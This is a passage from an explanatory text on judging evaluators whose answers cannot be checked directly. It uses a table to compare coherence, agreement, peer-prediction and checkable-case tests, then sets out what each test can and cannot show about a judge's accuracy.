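| Coherence | At least one of her probabilities is wrong | When coherent judges have been more accurate on similar questions |
| Agreement | She or the others are wrong | When the others judged separately and are known to do the task well |
| Peer prediction | Her answers reveal little about the others' answers | When the others' answers depend on the truth and not on some easier feature |
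| Checkable parts and simulated cases | She was wrong about those parts or cases | Always, but only for those parts and similar cases |

Repeated cases and coherence tests are therefore mainly useful for disqualifying a judge, and even then one failure is weak grounds for doing so, as Leela's errors show. Agreement and peer prediction can provide evidence that a judge is accurate, but only if the evaluator already has some reason to trust the group. Of these tests, only checkable parts and simulated cases compare the judge's answers directly with right answers.

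The percentages in the coherence example also have to be estimated from data. Paleka and colleagues could relate coherence to accuracy because they had forecasts with known outcomes. In a field where outcomes have never been known, an evaluator can see that a judge passed a coherence test but can't measure how often an unskilled judge would pass it too.
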